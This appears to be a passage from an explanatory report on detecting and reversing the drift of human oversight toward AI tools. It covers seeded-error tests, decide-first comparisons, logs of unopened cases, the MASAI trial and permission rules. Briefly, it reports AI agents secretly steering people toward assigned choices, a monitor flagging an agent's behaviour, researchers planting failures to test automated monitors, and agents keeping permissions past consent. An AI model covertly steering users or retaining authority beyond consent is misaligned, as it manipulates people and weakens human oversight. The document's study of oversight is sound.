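In a seeded-error test, an organisation places known mistakes among a tool's outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. This estimates c directly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two precedents outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners examine, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the laboratory's assessors already know.

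Suppose the insurance office plants 100 wrong recommendations over a year, eight or nine a month among the 200 that officers review, and the officers catch 60. The catch rate is 60% with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If officers caught 80 of 100 the year before, the drop is 20 points with a margin of about 12, which is good evidence of a decline. With only 25 planted errors a year, chance could easily explain the same drop. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many planted errors.

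A small office could get its answer sooner by planting all 100 wrong recommendations in one month, but the test would be less realistic because mistakes would be far more common than usual. Wolfe's experiment with cluttered images showed that people find a larger share of targets when there are more to find. Even planting eight a month would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to nearly 9%.

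The calculation also treats the 100 results as independent. If two of the ten officers miss nearly everything, the real uncertainty is larger than the calculation shows. For an officer who catches six errors out of ten, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so a test of this size is too small for judging individuals.

#### Which errors to plant

The catch rate depends heavily on the errors chosen. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the insurance office planted easier errors in the second year, its officers would seem to have improved. It should write one pool of errors and draw from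 it at random each year.

The test pool should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information. People may do better, but an organisation cannot tell from a test with only wrong figures whether officers would notice that a summary fails to mention a letter.

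Planted errors also have to be unambiguous. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, ten annotators judged the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An office that plants debatable refusals will count reasonable differences of opinion as missed mistakes. But clear-cut errors are probably easier to catch than many real ones, so the test may overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

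An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 planted errors, so the office also has to measure how often officers reject correct recommendations.

#### When to run the test

Officers should be given the planted errors during their normal workload, because how many they catch depends on how much time they have to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught a third of the errors planted in financial briefs when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it had nine lookups.

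People also check more carefully when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how much reviewers normally catch. A recent failure may also make people more careful. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a manager who tests staff the week after a publicised mistake can expect them to catch more than they usually would.

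#### Planting errors in live casework

The most serious risk is that a refusal planted as a test reaches a real person. Even if the office corrects it the next day, someone waiting for housing may already have given up a flat. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly introducing simulated anomalies, but only where this harms neither the people affected nor the operators' performance. This is easier for airports because showing a fictitious weapon on a screen doesn't alter the passenger's bag.

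An office can use closed files with altered names, though an officer may recognise one or try to phone the claimant. If it uses live files, the software should hold every planted decision until somebody outside the team has corrected it. For asylum and housing decisions, where even a delay can do harm, closed files are the only defensible choice.

The test also takes time that officers would otherwise spend on real claimants. At 15 minutes each, 100 planted claims take officers 25 hours, and experienced staff have to write the errors and check that they are errors.

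Staff may resent being deceived, so the office can tell them that it runs tests, but not when, and promise not to use the results in appraisals. Without that promise, officers may protect themselves by rejecting more of everything, which delays valid claims. The ICO lists a version of this method, called "mystery shopping", as optional.

Long-established tests need checking too. GAO reported in 2016 that airports were not sending complete results from the fictitious-weapon tests to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO later reviewed a different programme, which ran undercover tests at airports, and noted that in 2015 the agency had found deficiencies in its own testing process.

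### Decisions made with and without the tool

In a decide-first comparison, the office hides the tool's output until the officer has recorded a decision, then reveals it and lets the officer change the decision. Suppose officers do this for 100 claims. Their first answers match the tool's in 80, and they switch to the tool's answer in 18 of the other 20. The final agreement rate is 98%, but the officers reached 80 of those 98 answers before seeing the tool's output. Independent experts would have to judge whether the 18 changes were improvements.

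Repeating the exercise each year could also reveal a loss of skill, if officers' unaided answers become less accurate on claims of similar difficulty. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of this kind. But deciding first requires officers to read the file, so the comparison measures what they can do when they have to, and they may do much less in their everyday work.

The office can instead withhold the tool entirely from a random share of cases. Suppose officers refuse 24 of 200 claims without the tool and 40 of 200 with it. The refusal rate is eight points higher with the tool, and the margin of error is about seven points, so the tool is probably changing outcomes. This comparison can detect effects that officers don't notice, such as that of an incomplete summary.

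Comparing cases handled with and without the tool cannot show which group got the better decisions. Officers may take special care over a case without the tool, or may be out of practice at deciding without it. They must not choose which cases go without the tool, because they might pick the easy ones.

Withholding a tool can be unfair to the people whose cases take longer or get a worse decision. The office can justify this while it doesn't know whether the tool helps, but the justification weakens as evidence accumulates.

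Researchers can isolate a tool's influence more directly by varying what it recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Outside an experiment, an organisation could vary the recommendations only by deliberately steering real decisions.

### Time, unread cases and reasons

#### Time spent on each case

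If an officer approves a 50-page file ten seconds after opening it, the officer has not read it. A longer time does not show that the officer did read it, because a file can stay open while the officer is at lunch. Quick approval is not always a sign of poor review either, since experienced staff may work quickly and well.

The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect. They were not typing for about 62% of the time on tasks where they caught it, compared with 43% where they missed it. Software that measured effort by keystrokes would have counted most of the time spent on the better reviews as idle. Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped either, since they rated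 their confidence at four or five out of five for 79% of the defects they missed.

For AI agents, the time a person takes to intervene also matters, because a right to stop an agent is less useful if stopping it takes hours. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that.

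#### Cases that no person opened

The share of cases that nobody opened is the easiest measure to interpret, because nobody can have assessed a case without opening it. This holds only if the office counts every case. Among the 200 claims that the insurance officers review, the unopened share may be zero, but among all 1,000 it could be as high as 80%. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, similarly points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

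A high share does not prove the decisions are bad, so the office should examine a random sample of the unopened cases. If an experienced officer checks 100 of the 800 and finds no errors, around 20 of the 800 could still be wrong.

Sampling does not replace review where the law requires a person to be involved. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 would require meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, and the law firm Burges Salmon explains that occasional spot checks would not be enough.

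#### Reasons that do not repeat the tool's

A manager can pick a few recent decisions and ask the officer to explain each one and give a relevant fact from the file that the tool's summary left out. Officers who have read the file can usually do this, while those who know only the summary will tend to repeat it.

This works best in conversation, because in writing an officer can get a chatbot to reword the tool's reasons. It can also be unfair to a careful officer. If a policy expired before the accident, for example, the officer and the tool should both give that as the reason.

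Reasons are particularly useful where there is no agreed right answer to test against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the correct outcome is often uncertain or can change, which makes it hard to prove that a tool unduly influenced someone. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

### Comparing the procedure with practice

Measurements like these can show that people have stopped checking, but not how the work is now divided. To find that out, someone has to compare the written procedure with what staff do.

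Interviewers get better answers by asking staff to go through the last case they handled than by asking how they handle cases in general, because people asked the general question tend to repeat the official procedure. Even staff who answer honestly may not know that they have stopped checking the AI's work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking unimportant work, but others realised they had stopped only when something went wrong. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

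Watching people work can fill some of these gaps. An observer may see an officer approve claims from the summary screen or paste a file into an unapproved chatbot. People are more careful when someone is watching, so the observer should stay for several days and should not be the officers' manager.

The office should also keep a dated record of who performs each of the four stages of a decision. It writes the first version when it adopts the tool, and later versions record what staff actually do.

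| Stage | At adoption | Two years later | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Tool gathers the documents | Tool gathers the documents | Software settings |
| Analysing it | Officer reads the documents | Tool summarises and scores each claim; officer reads the summary | Log of opened files, observation |
| Choosing what to do | Officer picks the claims to examine and decides them | Tool ranks the claims and fills in a decision; officer confirms it | Decide-first comparison, update notes |
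| Doing it | Officer issues the decision | Software issues it after 48 hours unless an officer stops it | Software settings |

The EDPS checklist calls for a new review of oversight whenever the system changes. Those reviews would miss gradual changes in habits, so the office also needs fixed dates for updating the record. An office that kept no record when it adopted the system can reconstruct part of one from old training materials, screenshots and the vendor's update notes.

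For AI agents, the record should include what each agent has permission to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes permission lists as one of the easiest ways for AI companies to start tracking their oversight, and reviews of how well past oversight worked as the most laborious. It recommends using several measures together because each has weaknesses.

### Who has published results?

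Few organisations have published measurements of this kind. The clearest example from a regulator is the ICO's inquiry into recruitment. According to Keystone Law's *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI* (2026), the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO concludes that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager trained to review everyone studies the candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections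 as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate.

The inquiry shows that an outsider can learn a lot by comparing what an employer says it does with what it actually does. It does not establish that managers once read every application and later stopped, because some may have ignored low-scoring applicants from the start.

Anthropic has published something close to a dated record of how much AI does in its own AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Its model Claude then investigated how much AI did in each, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the result on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

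By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means the AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic also reported that its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them.

These figures are unusually detailed, but an AI system rated its own share of the work. Pistillo and colleagues add that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, and they want companies to report such cases separately. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor these figures.

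Published tests of the reviewers are even rarer. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a test of 1,053 hired coders, but the coders were not doing their usual jobs. Apollo Research has planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review what those monitors flag. The Home Office's checks on asylum summaries measured the tool's mistakes but not whether caseworkers noticed them.

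No public body or insurer appears to have published a seeded-error test of its own caseworkers in 2025 or 2026. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most academic research either uses artificial tasks or is conceptual, so it does little to fill the gap. Some organisations may have run tests and kept the results private. If an insurer found that its officers caught one mistake in ten, a claimant could use that result as evidence in a lawsuit.

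## What can be done once a shift is found?

An organisation that finds a tool has taken over a decision can give the judgement back to people, transfer it to the tool openly and accept the duties that come with that, or withdraw the tool. If it does none of these, it will go on telling people that a member of staff decided their case, knowing that this is often untrue.

The choice depends mostly on how the tool's decisions compare with careful human ones, and on whether the law requires a person to make the decision. An office that has never made that comparison does not yet have a good case for openly transferring responsibility to the tool.

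### Giving the judgement back to people

This is the obvious response when the law requires a human decision, or when staff know things the tool does not, as the child-welfare hotline staff did. Telling staff to read more carefully will achieve little if the screen, the caseload and the targets stay the same.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" refers to designs that make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button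 to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, and none of the three was clearly better than the others. Across all the meals, they gave no better results than immediate advice. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most with the AI's mistakes, so an office that asks its staff which screen they prefer may choose one that helps less.

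A more recent experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), tested the decide-first design on professional judgements. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the advice was misleading, trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing it agreed with the experts 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

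An office with a good tool would gain less. If the same differences held for a tool that is right 95% of the time, deciding first would add 0.8 percentage points of accuracy when the tool is wrong (0.05 × 16.2) and subtract 0.95 points when it is right (0.95 × 1.0). The second figure is very uncertain, and the true effect could be a small gain or a much larger loss. The experiment is good evidence that deciding first protects people from bad advice, but it does not show that an office would make fewer mistakes overall.

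Lighter designs have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) ran two experiments on partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot steered 150 people towards particular choices while they planned a trip and a work presentation. A warning at the right moment cut the share of choices that followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable extra benefit, though with 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small one.

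All of these experiments were short, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts through a year of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. For example, an insurance officer who must enter a decision before seeing the tool's could type "pay" every time and then accept whatever the tool decides.

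#### Keeping the two judgements apart

An office can prevent officers from copying the tool's answer by never showing it to them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. The simulation used ten existing sets of judgements, including skin cancer diagnoses and the detection of faked videos. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

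The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An office mainly worried about rare, serious errors by the tool might therefore do better with a different method.

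The second opinions also take time. Berger and colleagues needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. At those rates, the insurance office would need 44 to 98 extra reviews a month for its 200 reviewed claims, adding 11 to 25 hours to the 50 that careful checking already takes.

#### Smaller caseloads

None of these designs will help much if staff have no time to think. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the time each case needs and C is the reviewers' available time. The best evidence that time matters is a study of US patent examiners, which Naito cites. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The study looked at experienced staff doing real work, but it was not about AI.

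Hiring more reviewers reduces caseloads directly, but it may not be enough where AI also makes cases easier to submit. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review, using features a computer can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. Nobody has tried the scheme, and the calculations behind it use assumed figures. It would also be hard to justify for housing or asylum, where a limit would keep people who need a decision out of review.

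#### When more review means less attention

Managers who discover that nobody reads most of the files may order staff to read all of them. If the insurance office did this without adding hours, its officers would have to cover 1,000 claims instead of 200 in the same 50 hours. They would have three minutes for each claim instead of 15, which is too little time to examine any of them properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents that ask for approval too often.

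The objection is strong against adding reviews without adding hours, but weaker against concentrating the same hours on fewer decisions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review. The woman running the project controlled what went into the live product and what the agents carried over as lasting instructions, and she kept the live data out of their reach, but she did not inspect every line. Adding AI reviewers shifted some of her work to judging what each one had examined and how far to trust its findings.

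This evidence comes from one project with no comparison group. An insurer could copy the approach by having officers study every proposed refusal and a random sample of payments. But it would then have to state openly that the tool decides the other payments, which is a partial transfer of responsibility.

#### Practice without the tool

Staff who have lost the habit of deciding may also need practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They have not tested either proposal. The evidence on skill loss is also mixed, so nobody can say how much practice is enough.

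Handling some claims without the tool can take little extra time. If officers did this for 20 of their 200 monthly claims, and each claim took 15 minutes instead of five, the office would spend a little over three extra hours a month. If the office chose the 20 at random, it could also compare decisions made with and without the tool.

### Transferring the decision openly

Openly transferring decisions to the tool makes sense when it decides at least as well as careful staff and the law allows it. This ends the pretence of human review that Ben Green criticises, and it frees staff for cases where they can improve the outcome. The organisation should tell people that software makes the decisions, explain the reasons to them, give them a way to reach a person who can change the outcome, and keep checking the results. A manager should answer for the tool's decisions, because caseworkers no longer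 make them.

#### The MASAI trial

A Swedish breast-screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), is an example of a well-tested transfer. Two radiologists normally read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to that method or to one in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

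The AI method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the method found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, without a significant rise in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign that the method found cancers worth treating, not just more harmless ones.

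Finding more cancers does not prove that one radiologist is enough, because a second might have caught some that the first missed. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial was designed to test whether the AI method was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it was not. The difference of about 11 women could be due to chance, although some headlines announced it as a 12% cut in these cancers.

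#### How this differs from drift

The AI's score in MASAI determined whether a second radiologist would look at a scan, which gave the AI real authority. A hospital could drift into much the same arrangement if its second readers gradually stopped looking closely at scans the software rated low. Its records would still show two readings, and nobody would know how many cancers the second readers no longer caught.

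The Swedish researchers wrote down the rule before they started, kept a comparison group and counted the mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden. They also checked partway through that the new method was not doing harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, the new method had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the comparison group. A radiologist still read every scan, whereas the insurance office's tool leaves 800 claims without close examination.

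The trial tested only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so its result may not apply to later versions. The trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of the decision support. It also does not show how carefully a single radiologist will read low-scoring scans after several years of finding almost nothing in them. A hospital that adopts the method would have to keep counting interval cancers.

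Few offices could run a trial of this size, but the housing office could compare several hundred of the tool's proposals with independent decisions by experienced staff, and follow up the refusals. The evidence would be weaker than that from a randomised trial, but much better than none.

### Withdrawing the tool

Withdrawing the tool is the right response when staff cannot check it effectively and the organisation cannot justify letting it decide, for example because nobody can find out how often it is wrong or because its mistakes do severe and lasting harm. The Home Office withdrew its visa-sorting algorithm, although under threat of a lawsuit.

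Removing a useful tool also causes mistakes. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people working alone found the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with about 56% for those with AI, even though the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. Removing a tool can also fail if the office has cut staff since buying it. The office would need to restore staffing or lower its targets before switching the tool off.

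Sometimes an office can keep an AI tool and remove only its recommendations. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a web experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave its advice as a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

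This supports switching off the housing tool's suggested outcomes and keeping its summaries. The office would still have to test whether caseworkers notice what the summaries omit.

### Keeping the written rule and the practice together

Whichever response an organisation chooses, everyday practice can diverge from the written rule again. Several measures could make that harder, but most are still proposals.

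#### Permissions that expire

If the developer's rule allowing any Python program had ended with the work on the claims form, the agent would have had to ask again before deleting records six months later. The *CreepScope* simulation supports this kind of limit, but nobody seems to have tested it with people at work.

An expiry date alone is a crude limit on a permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlast its task or run out in the middle of it. The paper suggests limiting permissions by task or number of uses, with human confirmation for actions with serious consequences. It also warns that asking for confirmation too often leads people to grant broad, permanent approval, as many users of coding agents did before automatic approval became the default.

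Research on how to respond to a shift is at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 publications dealt with what an agent is authorized to do. According to the survey, an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and there is usually no mechanism to detect this.

#### A fresh approval when the tool changes stage

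A new approval is most useful when a tool moves from one stage of a decision to the next. The housing office could have kept the suggested outcomes switched off until the manager responsible for the manual had approved them. For agents, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes reconsidering a permission when the underlying model, the agent's memory or the phase of the task changes, rather than asking about every action or never asking again. The user also sets an upper limit on the agent's authority, which the agent cannot exceed however well it performs.

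Someone first has to notice the change of stage. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how independently an agent handles each task, which a company could track over the agent's life. The researchers have tried it only in a simulated beer supply chain.

Medical software already has binding rules on changes. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance before making a major change to a device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration can also approve planned updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes each change, its risks and how the company will test it. Updates under the plan generally have to stay within the device's intended use.

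An office could write the same conditions into its vendor contract, so that accuracy fixes go through routinely but a new function that makes recommendations does not. These rules would have caught the update to the housing tool, but not the caseworkers' habit of reading only the summary.

#### Equal effort for accepting and overriding

An office can remove the extra work of disagreeing with the tool by asking officers for a reason whether they agree or disagree, or by never asking for one. If it always asks, and each reason takes two minutes, writing reasons for 200 claims a month will take almost seven hours. Officers may also start pasting in the same sentence, and the result from *AI Watchdog* gives little reason to expect much from compulsory writing. Leaving the decision field blank would take less time, since officers would only have to select an answer, whether or not it matched the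 tool's. Researchers do not seem to have tested either version in a real office, but there is a case for removing a known obstacle to disagreement even if the effect is small.

#### A named person who reports changes in use

Someone also has to look for changes in how staff use a tool. US bank regulators have come closest to writing this down. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' statistical models, such as those that estimate loan losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk. It says a bank that extends a model's use should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. It also advises banks to specify who is responsible for each part of a model's life, and to watch for conditions that could make a minor model important.

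This guidance concerns how a bank uses a model, so it can apply even when the software has not changed. But it does not require anyone to report a change in use, and supervisors will not criticise banks for ignoring it. For now, it also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. This leaves out the summarising tools and agents whose role can most easily grow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

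An office could also make one person responsible for reporting changes in how the tool is used, and set fixed dates for comparing the manual with what staff do. No published study has tested this proposal. The person chosen should not be the manager whose targets depend on the tool. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues similarly that whoever controls an agent's setup should not be the one who benefits most from a lack of scrutiny. The person who reports changes also needs the power to pause the tool, or they may be blamed when nobody acts on their reports.
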